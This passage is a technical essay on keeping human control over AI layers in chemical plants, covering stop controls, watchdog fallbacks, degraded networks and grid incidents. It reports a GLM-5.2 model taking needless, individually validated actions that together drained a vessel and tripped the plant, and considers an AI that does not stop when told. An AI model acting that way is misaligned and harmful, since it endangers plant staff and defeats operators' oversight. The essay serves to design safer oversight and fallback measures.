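A validator that examines one action at a time can miss the combined effect of several. Suppose a drum holds 40 tonnes more than its low-level trip point, with 100 tonnes an hour flowing in and 100 flowing out. The AI cuts the inflow to 90 to relieve a hot reactor. A 30-minute simulation shows a loss of five tonnes, so the validator accepts the action. Twenty minutes later, the AI raises the outflow to 110 to help another unit. A new 30-minute simulation shows a loss of ten tonnes, and the validator accepts that action too. If nothing else corrects the level, the drum trips a little under two hours later.

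Something similar happened in both GLM-5.2 trips that Alhazmi studied. One was a needless intervention, since the reactor pressure was normal and nothing was approaching a limit. The model switched on one protective scheme, cut production, switched on the other scheme and moved setpoints. Each action passed the validator, but together they drained a vessel until the plant tripped 16.5 hours into the episode. The validator simulated each action six hours ahead, but its simulation didn't include the actual disturbance, so it could predict that an action was safe when it wasn't.

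Neither approval nor a stop solves this by itself. An operator approving actions one at a time sees them much as the validator does, and an operator with a stop may not see the individual actions at all. Vyas and colleagues recommend monitoring the plant after a slow action and comparing its actual path with the predicted one. If the AI predicted that a production cut would steady the drum and the level is still falling ten minutes later, its next action should need more justification. Alhazmi's software already gave the model feedback on whether its earlier actions had worked as predicted, and the operator could use the same information.

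A plant could also limit the total change the AI can make without permission. For example, the AI might be allowed to cut the feed by up to 20% during an upset but need approval to cut it further, even in small steps. To catch the drum problem, the plant would need to limit the net loss from the drum as well as each flow.

The AI should probably act alone only on a short list of actions that are easy to reverse, such as a small feed cut, and need approval for actions such as starting equipment near people or opening a vent to the atmosphere. Engineers and operators could decide together, before an upset, which actions need approval. Honeywell's expert-checked responses are a partial example of this preparation, but checking each response separately doesn't show what happens when the system uses three of them together.

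### What the stop control has to do

None of these studies tested a stop control with operators, so the following requirements are inferred from the failures above and from ordinary control-room practice.

The operator needs a list of the AI's recent changes, displayed in a fixed place, as the tiles for critical alarms are. An entry might read: "10:14, reactor feed cut from 100% to 90%, cooling lost, temperature should fall by 10:20." The list should also show the total change in each variable since the upset began, because three 10% cuts are easy to overlook when listed separately. Substituted sensor readings should stay on the list until someone restores the real ones. Vyas and colleagues consider a full record of proposals, checks and outcomes essential for investigations, but an operator needs a version she can read in a few seconds during an alarm flood.

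One control should stop all the agents and cancel any commands waiting to run. If the operator pauses only the agent that adjusts the feed, another agent might respond to the result by changing the cooling. Preferably, the control should make the plant's controllers reject further commands from the AI. Honeywell runs its AI on separate hardware from the core controls, which protects those controls from the AI's computing load, but a pause that the AI server has to carry out might still fail if that server has frozen.

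Stopping a procedure halfway can create a new problem. If the AI has started a pump but hasn't yet opened its outlet valve, an immediate halt leaves the pump running against a closed valve, and the pump can overheat. Engineers need to define safe stopping points for each procedure and show the operator which step the plant has reached.

The operator also has to know what state the plant will be in after she presses the button. Returning everything to its earlier settings may be dangerous. If the AI cut the reactor's feed because the cooling had failed, restoring the feed would heat the reactor again. Holding the current settings is usually safer, provided the operator can see how they differ from normal and reverse them one by one. She may also want a prepared move to a low, stable production rate, since holding the current settings won't help if they are draining a vessel. In Alhazmi's system,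 the model could switch the two protective schemes on but not off. Both would still be running after a stop, and an operator who didn't know this might find the plant responding strangely to her adjustments.

If the operator takes over a valve and later returns it to automatic, the loop has to resume from her setting. *OperAItor* gives the usual method for a controller whose output is

*u* = *b* + *K*·*e* + *I*

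Here *b* is the normal valve opening, *K*·*e* is the correction for the present error, and *I* is the correction built up from past errors. Suppose the operator has the cooling valve at 60%, *b* is 50 and *K*·*e* is 3. The controller sets *I* to 60 − 50 − 3 = 7, so its first output is also 60%. If it used an old *I* of −5, the valve would jump to 48% and reduce the cooling just as the operator turned to another task.

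Finally, once stopped, the AI must stay off until a person turns it back on. Both research systems call the AI again when certain new alarms arrive, and one set of *OperAItor* runs allowed a new decision every five minutes. If the stop cancelled only the current action, the next alarm in a flood could restart the AI within seconds. Many protective trips already latch, so an operator has to reset them after the plant has returned to a safe condition. A latched stop would let the operator set the reactor's valve without also having to watch for the AI moving it back.

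## What does an operator lose when the control network degrades?

A latched stop is useless if the operator's command never reaches the controllers, and she has no reason to use it if her screen wrongly shows a healthy plant. The control network can cause either problem by failing outright, slowing down, dropping some signals or delivering wrong ones.

### Six kinds of degradation

The table applies each kind to the reactor from earlier sections. It assumes that the AI layer gets its readings over the same network as the operator, and that the trip button has its own wiring to the SIS.

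| Degradation | What the operator sees | What the AI layer receives | Which overrides still work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | Real but old readings, and equipment that responds late | The same old readings | All five, though manual control of a loop becomes slow and unstable |
| Frozen values | A steady, normal-looking 80 °C | Usually the same 80 °C | All five if commands get through, but nothing prompts her to use them |
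| Partial loss | Live readings from some equipment and none from the rest | An incomplete set, perhaps with estimates in the gaps | Rejecting advice, the trip and field action; the other two only where the link still works |
| Loss of view | Blank values or a dark screen | Nothing | Rejecting advice, the trip and field action; other commands may get through, but she can't see the result |
| Loss of control | Live readings that don't respond to her commands | Live readings, while its own commands may also fail | Rejecting advice, the trip and field action |
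| False data | Believable but wrong readings | The same wrong readings | All five, but she may choose the wrong one or see no need for any |

If the operator and the AI use different links, the operator's link can fail while the AI's keeps working. The AI then goes on adjusting the reactor, and she can't watch or stop it from her screen. She would have to trip the plant or send a technician, even though the AI and the controllers might be working normally.

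Network delay can make an operator overcorrect when she controls a loop by hand. Suppose the reactor is 5 °C too hot, and opening the cooling valve by 10 percentage points would correct this. Sending a command and getting back a reading that shows its effect takes a minute in total. If she opens the valve by 10 points every 20 seconds, she will have opened it by 30 points before she sees the effect of the first change. Even if the reactor responds at once, it ends up 10 °C too cold. She can prevent this by waiting a minute after each change, but then she can make only about four changes in the 4 minutes she has to avoid a trip.

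*Managing the Effects of Degraded Digital Instrumentation and Control Conditions*, a December 2025 report from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), lists unstable operator actions among the effects of communication delays. It updates *The Effects of Degraded Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems on Human-system Interfaces*, a 2010 report that John O'Hara and colleagues at Brookhaven National Laboratory wrote for the NRC. The research covers ordinary failures and leaves out sabotage and cyberattacks.

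A frozen reading is hard to spot because it looks like good control. Real measurements usually fluctuate a little, so a temperature of exactly 80.0 °C for ten minutes should look suspicious, but an operator with hundreds of readings won't check each one for fluctuation. An AI may respond to a frozen value by increasing its correction. If its target for the reactor is 83 °C and the reading stays at 80 °C, it may cut the cooling a little further every minute while the real temperature climbs past 83 °C.

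False data can also look consistent, especially when the computer calculates some of the values on the screen. NRC illustrates this with a tank that has sensors for its level and outflow but none for its inflow. The computer calculates the inflow as

inflow = outflow + *A* × (rise in level per minute)

where *A* is the tank's cross-section. Take a tank of 10 m² with one cubic metre a minute flowing in and the same amount flowing out. Its level sensor is drifting upwards by 1 cm a minute. The calculated inflow is 1 + 10 × 0.01 = 1.1 m³ a minute, so the operator sees a rising level and a plausible reason for it, and neither is real. A third sensor on the inlet would have shown the two flows matching while the level rose, which points to a bad instrument. An AI that received only the same two measurements would have no contradiction to detect either.

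### Why a partial failure can be worse than a blank screen

Suppose one electrical fault stops the reactor's cooling and also blanks the operator's screen. If her rule is to cut the feed whenever she can't see the reactor's readings, she can start at minute 0 instead of waiting for the temperature alarm at minute 6. That gives her 10 minutes to avoid a trip instead of the 4 she would usually have after the alarm. If the screen instead freezes at 80 °C, the alarm may never reach her, and she could be unaware of the problem until the reactor trips.

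Backup equipment has a similar weakness. A standby computer typically takes over when the main one stops, and a watchdog timer starts a fallback when an expected signal stops arriving. But a computer that keeps sending old numbers may trigger neither.

The best evidence on how professionals cope comes from a 2019 study at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway, which the NRC summarises. Two nuclear plant crews each went through five simulated scenarios, one with every instrument working and four with missing or incorrect indications. The instruments failed during accidents such as a burst tube in a steam generator. The crews noticed the bad indications in most scenarios. When they missed one, they were concentrating on the details of a procedure or on parts of the accident that didn't depend on the failed instrument.

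When a crew noticed an incorrect reading, it was usually because someone had told everyone it looked suspect and the crew had checked it against others. Sometimes an operator opened a valve and saw that a reading didn't change as it should have. Even then, the crews were confused at first and took longer to deal with the accident, and failed instruments led them to some wrong procedures. Operators trusted the displays less after incorrect readings than after missing ones. With only two crews, the researchers couldn't measure the size of these effects.

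Larger experiments have used mostly students and much simpler processes. Reising and Sanderson asked 44 college students, in four groups, to run a simulated pasteuriser and tell failed sensors from failed equipment. Two groups had a graphical display that showed how the measurements were related, and two had an ordinary diagram of the pipes and instruments. Within each pair, one group had a full set of sensors and the other had a minimal set, with the computer calculating the missing measurements. Only the students with the graphical display and all the sensors diagnosed at least half of the faults correctly. Those with the same display but fewer sensors did worst.

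Moray and colleagues found a related problem in a display that joined the readings from 35 sensors into a single curve. It helped people detect and diagnose faults, but one failed sensor distorted the curve so badly that the display became very hard to interpret, even though the other 34 readings were fine and would have stayed readable on separate gauges. A one-sentence AI summary of a whole unit could have the same weakness.

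The NRC recommends marking suspect readings, distinguishing measured values from calculated ones where possible, and giving operators an alarm when the control equipment itself degrades. The screen might also show the current communication delay when it is longer than usual. These measures would help an operator decide whether she can safely take over a loop. If a temperature is marked "90 seconds old", for example, she would have good reason to cut the feed and leave the valve alone.

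### Too many alarms, or none

A network fault can start an alarm flood even if the process is running normally. A faulty network switch might carry 120 readings, each of which raises a "bad signal" alarm when contact is lost. If the switch drops out and recovers once a minute, the operator gets 1,200 alarms in ten minutes, more than three times as many as the failed cooling-water pump produced before rationalisation. None of these alarms is about the reactor, and the operator could easily miss a real temperature alarm among them.

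Engineers can replace the 120 alarms with a single alarm for the switch. They must also prevent state-based alarm logic from treating missing signals as evidence of a shutdown and suppressing alarms the operator needs.

A fault can also silence the alarms, and operators in a well-run plant expect a quiet alarm list. If a plant averages one alarm every ten minutes and the alarms are independent, the chance of a half-hour with no alarms is e⁻³, or about 5%. At five alarms every ten minutes, it is e⁻¹⁵, or about one in three million. Good alarm management therefore makes a failed alarm system harder to notice, unless the system sends a regular test signal and warns the operator when that signal stops.

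### The 2003 blackout

On 14 August 2003, operators at FirstEnergy, an electricity company in Ohio, worked for almost an hour and a half without alarms before one of them reported the problem. The alarm software had stalled while processing a single alarm, and new data piled up until the software's buffers overflowed. The system had no way to alert operators that the alarm software had failed.

| Time | In the computers and on the grid | In the control room |
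|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | Last valid alarm arrives; the software stalls soon afterwards | Nobody realises |
| 14:32 | A neighbouring company phones about a line that briefly tripped | Operators have no alarm for it and take no action |
| 14:41 | The main server fails and the backup takes over | Computer staff receive an automatic page |
| 14:54 | The backup server fails | Computer staff don't tell the operators |
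| 15:05 | First of three major lines trips | Operators don't know |
| 15:08 | Staff restart the main server; the alarms stay frozen | Staff believe they have fixed it |
| 15:32 and 15:41 | The second and third lines trip | Operators hear of trouble by telephone |
| 15:42 | | An operator tells computer staff that nothing is updating |
| 16:06 | A fourth major line trips and the failure spreads | |

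The backup server failed because it had taken over the stalled alarm program along with all the others. While both servers were down, the operators' screens took up to 59 seconds to refresh, instead of the usual one to three. An operator who needed four screens to understand a problem might have waited nearly four minutes. Chart recorders on the wall kept moving but drew flat lines at the last valid reading, and investigators found no sign that anyone noticed.

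Repairing the alarms required a complete restart, during which the operators would have lost more of the control system. By the time they understood that the alarms had failed, the grid was already in a precarious state, so they decided against restarting.

About 50 million people lost power, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*. FirstEnergy's operators could still send commands through the control system for most of the afternoon, and investigators calculated that cutting off 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the fourth line tripped could have averted the blackout. FirstEnergy could disconnect only a few of those customers remotely, so it would have had to send people to switch off many of the others. It never tried to cut demand, because for most of the afternoon its operators didn't know they had an emergency.

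NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), the final report of the organisation that set reliability rules for North American grids, blames the decisions of people and organisations and rejects the failed alarm processor as a root cause. The telephone calls support that view, since neighbouring companies, power stations and the regional grid coordinator all reported signs of trouble, but the operators rarely passed them on to each other. Still, with working alarms the operators wouldn't have had to piece the situation together from calls.

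None of the four cases in this section was a failure of AI, but an AI at FirstEnergy might have missed what the operators missed. If it had relied on the alarm list, it would have concluded that the grid was normal. If it had read the measurements directly, it could have spotted the lost lines, because the control system was still collecting mostly accurate data and sending it to the neighbours. An AI-run plant would be harder to rescue in one respect. FirstEnergy's operators only had to find out what had happened to their grid, but an operator who can see her AI-run plant again after an outage also has to find out what the AI changed in the meantime.

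### Browns Ferry, 2006

On 19 August 2006, too much network traffic stopped two large pumps that push water through the reactor core at Unit 3 of the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama. This left the reactor running at high power with low flow, a condition in which it can become unstable. The operators shut the reactor down by hand, as the plant's procedure required.

NRC's *Effects of Ethernet-Based, Non-Safety Related Controls on the Safe and Continued Operation* (2007) explains how network traffic can disable a controller. Some messages go to every device on a network, and each device has to spend time reading them even if they are meant for another. With enough of these messages, a device responds late or locks up. The plant's network ran at 10 megabits a second, enough to carry nearly 15,000 of the shortest messages each second. A controller that needed a tenth of a millisecond to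 read each message would take about a second and a half to read one second's traffic, leaving it no time to run a pump.

Tests at the plant confirmed that the pump controllers failed under traffic levels that could occur on the network. A controller in the water-purification system, on the same network, had failed at the same moment as the pump controllers. Investigators never established whether it caused the excess traffic or also failed because of it. Before restarting the reactor, the plant disconnected the pump controllers from the network. It later installed firewalls to limit traffic to them.

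Manual shutdown still worked because it didn't depend on the devices that had locked up. The NRC reports that only equipment outside the safety systems stopped responding, and warns that a similar event could be more serious if a plant connected other devices to the network. The operators' decision was also easy, because both pumps had obviously stopped and the procedure allowed only one response.

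The same thing could happen in an AI-run plant, where the AI may add to the traffic by requesting thousands of readings a minute. If the network then locks up the cooling controllers, switching off the AI might relieve the congestion, but the controllers may still need a reset. At Browns Ferry, operators had to switch the pump controllers off and on before they would run again. An AI-run plant may also lack such a clear rule for shutting down, so an operator who has lost contact with the AI but still gets responses from half the controllers could reasonably hesitate to do it.

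### Ukraine, 2015

On 23 December 2015, attackers took control of the systems at three Ukrainian electricity distribution companies and opened circuit breakers at substations. About 225,000 customers lost power, according to CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*. The report relies on interviews because the American team couldn't independently examine the technical evidence.

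The fullest technical account is *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by SANS, a cybersecurity training institute, and E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre. It counts at least 27 substations offline across the three companies and says the true number is probably higher, which seems right because it lists 30 at one company alone.

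The attackers locked the operators out of their workstations while using the control system to open the breakers. They also disabled the devices that relayed commands to the substations, so the operators couldn't have closed the breakers remotely even from a working screen. SANS and E-ISAC attribute the power cut to this loss of control. The attackers then erased computers, and the resulting loss of view only delayed the recovery. Thousands of automated calls also blocked at least one company's customer line, so people couldn't report outages.

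The companies could restore power only by sending crews to the substations, where they switched the equipment from automatic to manual and closed the breakers by hand. Power returned within three to six hours, according to SANS. This worked because the breakers could still be operated on site and the companies had people who knew how. The companies then ran their networks without their usual remote control while the computers were still infected. SANS warns that utilities that depend more on automation might not be able to restore large parts of their systems this way.

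Of the four cases, this one most resembles an AI that doesn't stop when told to. The breakers opened because the commands came through the normal control system, and a controller would carry out a harmful command from an AI layer for the same reason. CISA advises companies to plan how they would operate or shut down safely if the control system were actively working against them. Such a plan would also help if an AI went wrong by accident.

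A three-hour wait for a crew could be far too long at a chemical plant. An open breaker cuts off electricity, which is serious in December but leaves the line in a safe state. The hypothetical reactor would burst 20 minutes after losing its cooling. For such a plant, field action is a realistic override only if someone is already on site and close to the right valve.

### Poland, 2025

On 29 December 2025, attackers cut the links between at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms and the companies that run the local grids. CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report*, published a month later by Poland's national computer-emergency team, says the farms kept generating electricity, but the grid companies could no longer communicate with the farms' substations or control them remotely.

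The farms kept producing power because they didn't need the damaged equipment, which handled communication and remote control. These substations normally have no staff, so the remaining way to intervene was to send people. A technician on site might also have had less to work with than usual, because the attack had damaged the local operator's computer at some farms and, in two cases, disabled relays that detect and isolate electrical faults. A farm's output could therefore look normal while part of its protection was missing.

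The attack didn't threaten the stability of the national grid, and CERT Polska says that losing all 30 farms wouldn't have either. The units of a chemical plant depend on each other much more closely than the farms do. If one unit stops receiving instructions and holds its last setpoints, its neighbours may soon send it too much feed or too little cooling water. An AI that coordinates several units makes this more likely, because each unit's setpoints may be safe only in combination with the others' setpoints.

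A second incident that morning disabled the controllers themselves. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, published in August 2026, describes a plant that supplies heat to about 50,000 people. At around 7:00, the attackers stopped several of its controllers and locked them with a password. The steam turbine and the water-treatment system shut down. Neither switching off an AI layer nor putting a loop in manual from the control room would have helped, because the controllers that carry out such commands had stopped.

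The staff recovered by restoring the controllers to their factory settings and reloading the control programs from backups. They began at about 7:30, although the attackers stayed in the network until after 10:00. The outage was short, and no customer lost heat or electricity. The staff could recover this way because they had physical access to the controllers and usable backups, but resetting the controllers also erased logs that investigators could have used.

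In a plant where AI runs inside the controllers, as Yokogawa's new control block does, staff would need backups of the AI model and its settings as well as the ordinary programs. They would also need to know which version last worked properly, because reloading the wrong one could restart the plant with an AI that was trained on different equipment or aimed for different setpoints.

The staff first blamed the shutdown on contractors who were doing maintenance at the time. CERT Polska investigated it as a possible attack only because it knew of similar events elsewhere. In an AI-run plant, a bad decision by the AI would be another plausible explanation, and finding the real one could take months, as it did in this case. If a turbine stops for no apparent reason, the operator can't wait that long. She has to make the plant safe using equipment that would work whichever explanation is true.

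## What should the AI and the controllers do when the link fails?

A controller that loses contact with the AI can detect only that an expected message hasn't arrived. It can't distinguish between an AI crash, a network failure and an attacker cutting the connection. Engineers therefore have to decide in advance how long the controller should wait and what it should do next, and both choices have to be safe whatever the cause.

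In the usual handover, the AI layer sends a regular "alive" signal, and each signal restarts a watchdog timer in the controller. If the timer runs out, the controller switches to a mode that doesn't need the AI.

### How a control loop takes over from the AI

Foundation Fieldbus, a network standard for plant instruments, has offered this kind of handover since at least 2000. It lets sensors and valves run small pieces of control software called function blocks, including the PID calculation that holds a reactor's temperature. Rosemount's *Foundation Fieldbus Blocks* (2000), a manual for these devices, describes two modes that put a remote computer in charge, which in a modern plant could be the AI layer.

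In remote cascade mode, the computer sends a setpoint and the PID block calculates the valve opening, so if the link fails, the reactor's loop keeps correcting for disturbances to hold the last setpoint. In remote output mode, the computer sends the valve opening directly, so if the link fails, nothing corrects the temperature until the mode changes.

When a block falls back to another mode, which engineers call shedding, it switches to cascade, automatic or manual. In cascade, another function block supplies the setpoint; in automatic, the operator enters it; in manual, the operator sets the valve opening. The values the computer writes also serve as the signal that it is still running. According to Rosemount, a block sheds from remote cascade to automatic, or from remote output to manual, if no value marked "good cascade" arrives in time. An AI that detects a problem with itself could therefore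 hand over control deliberately by changing the mark.

Emerson's *DVC6200f Digital Valve Controller* (2022), the manual for a device that positions a valve, lists a default wait of 20 seconds. The device counts time in units of 1/32 of a millisecond, so 20 seconds is entered as 640,000. An engineer who typed 20 would get a timeout of less than a millisecond. Setting the timer to zero turns it off, and the block then waits for the AI indefinitely.

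Engineers must also tell the block which mode to shed to, and it reports a configuration error until they do. They can choose automatic, manual, the highest permitted mode that doesn't need the remote computer, or the mode the loop was in before the AI took over. The last option can unexpectedly leave nobody controlling the valve. If an operator had the loop in manual during a start-up and then handed it to the AI, a link failure weeks later would put it back in manual.

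Each choice comes with or without automatic return, which gives the block back to the AI as soon as the link recovers. Without automatic return, the loop stays in the fallback mode until someone selects the remote mode again.

### Where should the equipment go?

The new mode determines what controls the valve, but engineers also have to choose a setpoint or valve position. The examples below are hypothetical.

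| Response to a lost link | A process it suits | A process it endangers |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the last setpoint | A distillation column where the AI makes small temperature changes to save energy | A drum that the AI was draining temporarily, which goes on emptying |
| Return to a stored setpoint | A reactor that the AI had raised from 80 to 83 °C for a better yield | A boiler where the AI had cut the fuel because an air fan stopped, and the stored setting adds fuel without enough air to burn it |
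| Move the valve to a set position | A heater's fuel valve, which can close | A boiler's feedwater valve, since closing it boils the vessel dry and opening it overfills the vessel |
| Trip | A reactor that would run away within minutes without active cooling | The cooling-water supply for eight units, which would all overheat |

Holding the last setpoint disturbs the plant least, but it may become dangerous over time. Suppose the drum's contents are 40 tonnes above the low-level trip point and the AI had set the outflow 20 tonnes an hour above the inflow. Holding those settings is harmless during a ten-minute outage, but it trips the plant after two hours. The controller could hold the last setpoint for ten minutes and then reduce the outflow to match the inflow.

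A stored setpoint of 80 °C has no effect if the reactor's cooling valve is already fully open. Vyas and colleagues describe this as a situation where a language model could help by reducing throughput instead of calling for more cooling. The model can't do this once the link has failed, so engineers need to include a lower feed rate in the stored settings.

Foundation Fieldbus devices have a "fault state" that forces the valve to a preset position. In Emerson's device, the preset value defaults to zero, which normally means closed, so engineers must change it if they want a cooling valve to open. Staff can trigger the fault state by hand to check what the valve will do, preferably while the reactor is shut down.

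A trip is the simplest response to understand, but it is expensive if the network is unreliable. If a plant tripped whenever the AI was out of contact for 20 seconds, its managers would have a strong reason to lengthen the timer or turn it off. Tripping makes most sense where the regulatory loops can't hold the process without the AI, but even there it may be better to add a loop that can.

### Twenty seconds out of three minutes

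The time a watchdog takes to react uses up part of the process safety time. In this example, the reactor is smaller and faster than the one in earlier sections, with only 3 minutes between a loss of control and a burst. The AI sets the cooling valve directly, in remote output mode, and writes a new value every 5 seconds. The link fails just after a value has arrived. When the watchdog's 20-second timer expires, an alarm sounds and the loop sheds to manual, so the valve stays where the AI left it.

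Assume the valve opening is too small to keep the reactor stable, and the temperature keeps rising for 30 seconds after the operator cuts the feed. She must cut it by 180 − 30 = 150 seconds. In the second case, she recognizes the alarm 2 minutes later because of an alarm flood.

| Event | Quiet control room | Alarm flood |
|---|---|---|
| Link fails | 0 s | 0 s |
| Timer expires and alarm sounds | 20 s | 20 s |
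| Operator recognises the alarm | 20 s | 140 s |
| Last moment to cut the feed | 150 s | 150 s |
| Time left to understand, decide and act | 130 s | 10 s |

In a quiet control room, 130 seconds might be enough for a practised operator who knows what the alarm means. Ten seconds is less than half the 26 seconds professionals in the Louisiana experiment needed for an average alarm at the highest alarm rate.

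Halving the timeout would give her another 10 seconds but cause many false fallbacks. Suppose the network loses 1% of the AI's values at random, and a value due at the moment the timer expires arrives just too late. The AI sends a value every 5 seconds, or 17,280 a day. With a 10-second timeout, a single lost value would make the loop shed, which would happen about 170 times a day. With a 20-second timeout, the loop would shed only after three lost values in a row, which would happen about once every two months. Real losses tend to come in clusters, so false fallbacks would probably be more frequent than that with the longer timeout, but 10 seconds would clearly be too short on this network.

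A better solution is to shed to automatic. The PID loop would then start correcting the temperature at 20 seconds, with or without an alarm flood. If it also needs 30 seconds to stop the rise, it has 130 seconds to spare, and the operator only has to check that it is working. The SIS still has to trip the reactor in time if the cooling itself has failed.

Engineers could also avoid the problem by using remote cascade from the start. The AI would send setpoints and the loop would control the temperature throughout, so a lost link wouldn't by itself heat the reactor. Letting an AI move valves directly in a process this fast needs a strong justification.

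### Changing modes without moving the valve

Bumpless transfer means changing modes without a jump in the valve's position. A jump can occur whenever the old and new sources of control produce different values. When an operator returns a valve to automatic, the loop prevents a jump by adjusting its stored correction to match the valve opening she set. The AI and the loop need a similar arrangement for the setpoint.

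Suppose the AI is holding the reactor at 83 °C when the link fails, and the loop returns to a stored setpoint of 80 °C. Ten minutes later the link recovers and the AI sends 83 °C again. If the loop changes the valve by 4 percentage points for each degree of error, the cooling valve closes by 12 points at once. To prevent this, the function block sends the setpoint it is using back to the remote computer, as Rosemount describes. The AI can then start from 80 °C and rise by, say, half a degree a minute, which spreads the change over six minutes.

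A smooth transfer may still leave the plant at the wrong temperature. Emerson's device can make the setpoint follow the measured temperature while a remote computer sets the valve, so that the error is zero when the loop takes over. In the fast reactor, the temperature might rise from 80 to 86 °C during the 20 seconds before the timer expires. The loop would then take over with a setpoint of 86 °C and hold the reactor there. The valve wouldn't jump, and the operator might assume that the fallback had worked. Engineers can avoid this by having the loop return to a stored setpoint. The valve will then move suddenly, as it should when a reactor is overheating.

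### When the AI is connected but not working

An alive signal shows only that the program sending it is running. AI software often has one program that calculates setpoints and another that communicates with the plant. If the first freezes, the second may keep writing the last setpoint, 83 °C, every 5 seconds with its data quality marked as good. The watchdog timer then never expires, and the operator sees a connected AI that is making no changes.

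The signal should therefore depend on the AI completing its calculation. For example, the AI could send a counter that increases only after it has read new data, calculated a setpoint and checked the result. If the counter stops, the controller sheds the AI even if messages are still arriving. This catches a frozen program, but not one that is running normally and making bad decisions. For the second case, CISA advises plants to set thresholds for returning to non-AI control when the AI's output no longer meets performance or safety requirements. A plant might shed the AI if the reactor's temperature stayed more than 2 °C from the AI's prediction for ten minutes.

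Something outside the AI also has to do the checking. *Big Brains, Tiny Board* (2026) describes a camera system, run with the help of an AI agent, that monitors developing fruit flies. During its development, somebody working on a dashboard stopped a video service. This also stopped the recording, and nobody noticed for 51 hours. The developers then added a regular message confirming that the camera was working, so that a missing message would alert them even if the agent was disconnected. Without a similar check, a plant unit could run all weekend without its optimiser or monitor before anyone noticed.

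An AI can also be working properly but using old data. *Large Language Models in the Loop*, a 2026 survey of language models in control systems, describes two sources of delay. The model's answer depends on the state of the plant when the calculation began, and the control loop holds that answer until the next one arrives. If the model takes one minute to answer and the plant calls it every five minutes, the setpoint rests on data that are six minutes old by the time the next answer arrives, which is twice as long as the fast reactor would have taken to burst.

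The survey also gives a limit on how much a wrong value from the AI can immediately change the control signal. The limit is *L* × *δ*, where *L* measures how strongly the loop responds and *δ* is the error in the value. With *L* at 4 points per degree, a setpoint that is 3 degrees wrong moves the valve by at most 12 points at first. But the loop then keeps adjusting the valve until the reactor reaches the wrong temperature, so a small first movement doesn't make a bad setpoint safe to hold.

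Some factories already check the age of their data. *A Kafka-Centric Communication Fabric for Near-Real-Time, Cloud-Replicated Closed-Loop Manufacturing Process Control* (2026) describes a platform that automatically corrects machine settings on production lines, including extrusion lines. Each reading carries a timestamp and a quality mark, and the software rejects readings that are too old. The paper warns that reacting to data two seconds old can be worse than not reacting. Data sources also send an alive signal every one to two seconds. If the signal stops or too many readings are missing, the software disengages and the machine's own controller takes over. The paper doesn't report how often this fallback operated or whether it ever failed.

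A chemical plant could apply the same rule to the AI's commands. Each setpoint would carry the time of the oldest reading used to calculate it, and the controller would reject any setpoint based on data more than, say, a minute old. This works only if the clocks agree. If the AI's server stamps readings with a clock that runs two minutes fast, a two-minute-old temperature will look new.

### When the link keeps failing and recovering

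An unreliable link can be harder to handle than a dead one. If the AI sends a message every five seconds but the network delivers only every third one, messages arrive 15 seconds apart and a 20-second timer never expires. The controller should therefore also count lost messages over a longer period, such as ten minutes.

A slightly worse link could make the loop switch back and forth. Suppose the connection repeatedly works for 10 seconds and then fails for 30. With automatic return, the loop sheds the AI and takes it back once in every 40-second cycle, which makes 30 mode changes in ten minutes. Even if only the losses raise an alarm, one loop produces 15 alarms in that time, enough to count as an alarm flood by itself. The setpoint may also move between 80 and 83 °C at each change, which would keep the cooling from settling.

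*JW-ASTClaw* (2026) describes AI agents that run a solar telescope. The system stops using its remote language model after three failed checks in a row, each with a 5-second timeout, but resumes after a single successful call. This is reasonable for a telescope, where a needless switch might spoil an observation. In a plant, reconnecting the AI should be much harder than disconnecting it. The controller might require five minutes of unbroken communication and then let the operator decide whether to reconnect.

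Letting the AI return automatically has one advantage, since otherwise it may stay off until somebody notices. *Wactorz* (2026), a system of AI agents that write and repair their own software, keeps restarting crashed agents for this reason. After repeated crashes it waits longer each time, first for minutes and eventually for up to an hour. An unstaffed site could use similar delays for its AI link. In a staffed control room, the plant usually loses only some efficiency by waiting for the operator to bring the AI back, and the AI doesn't return while she is dealing with something else. If she stopped the AI herself, it must never restart automatically when the link recovers.

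### When every loop falls back at once

An AI that coordinates a large unit might send setpoints to 40 loops. If its link broke, all 40 would shed to their fallback modes within seconds. If each loop raised its own alarm, the operator would get 40 alarms for a single fault. If they all shed to manual and each needed ten seconds of attention a minute, the operator would have 400 seconds of work per minute. Manual is therefore a poor default for all but a few loops.

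Even in automatic mode, loops that are safe individually may conflict when they all fall back together. Suppose eight units share a cooling-water supply of 1,000 cubic metres an hour, and each is designed to open its cooling valve fully if it loses contact with the AI. A fully open valve draws 200 cubic metres an hour when supply is sufficient, but eight would need 1,600, so each unit would get only about 125. Testing the fallback on one unit at a time would not reveal this shortage.

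Setting different timers for each loop creates another problem. If the feed loop sheds after 20 seconds and the cooling loop after 60, the feed may return to its normal rate while the cooling is still at the low setting the AI chose for a reduced feed. The reactor then runs for 40 seconds on a combination of settings that neither the AI nor the engineers intended.

The unit's controllers should therefore fall back together, with one timer, one alarm and a planned order of changes. In the reactor, cooling would increase before feed. The safe-park program from the ethylene experiment is the closest tested example, but a compressor trip started it, and the experiment didn't include a lost AI link.

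### Cloud, local server or controller?

An AI in the cloud depends on the internet connection and the cloud provider as well as the plant's own network. CISA warns that cloud systems can add delay and that some industrial devices with built-in AI may need an internet connection to function. It advises plant owners to ask vendors whether their products can run on site or without continuous access to the cloud.

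Google's data centres were an early example of cloud control. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, explain that an earlier system only recommended settings, which operators found laborious to apply, while the newer AI controlled the cooling directly. Every five minutes it read thousands of sensors, predicted the energy use of different actions and sent its choice to the data centre, where the local control system checked it against separate limits. Energy efficiency improved by 12% at launch and by around 30% after nine months.

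If the AI broke a safety constraint, the cooling switched smoothly and automatically to a "neutral state". Operators could also turn off AI control at any time and return to the on-site rules that had run the cooling before. Google deliberately gave up some savings by keeping the AI within a narrower operating range than it might have used. A narrow range also makes a lost link easier to handle, because the last settings can't be far from normal. Gamble and Gao list constant communication between the cloud and the site as a safeguard, but they don't say how long the local system would wait for a missing message or what settings the neutral state used.

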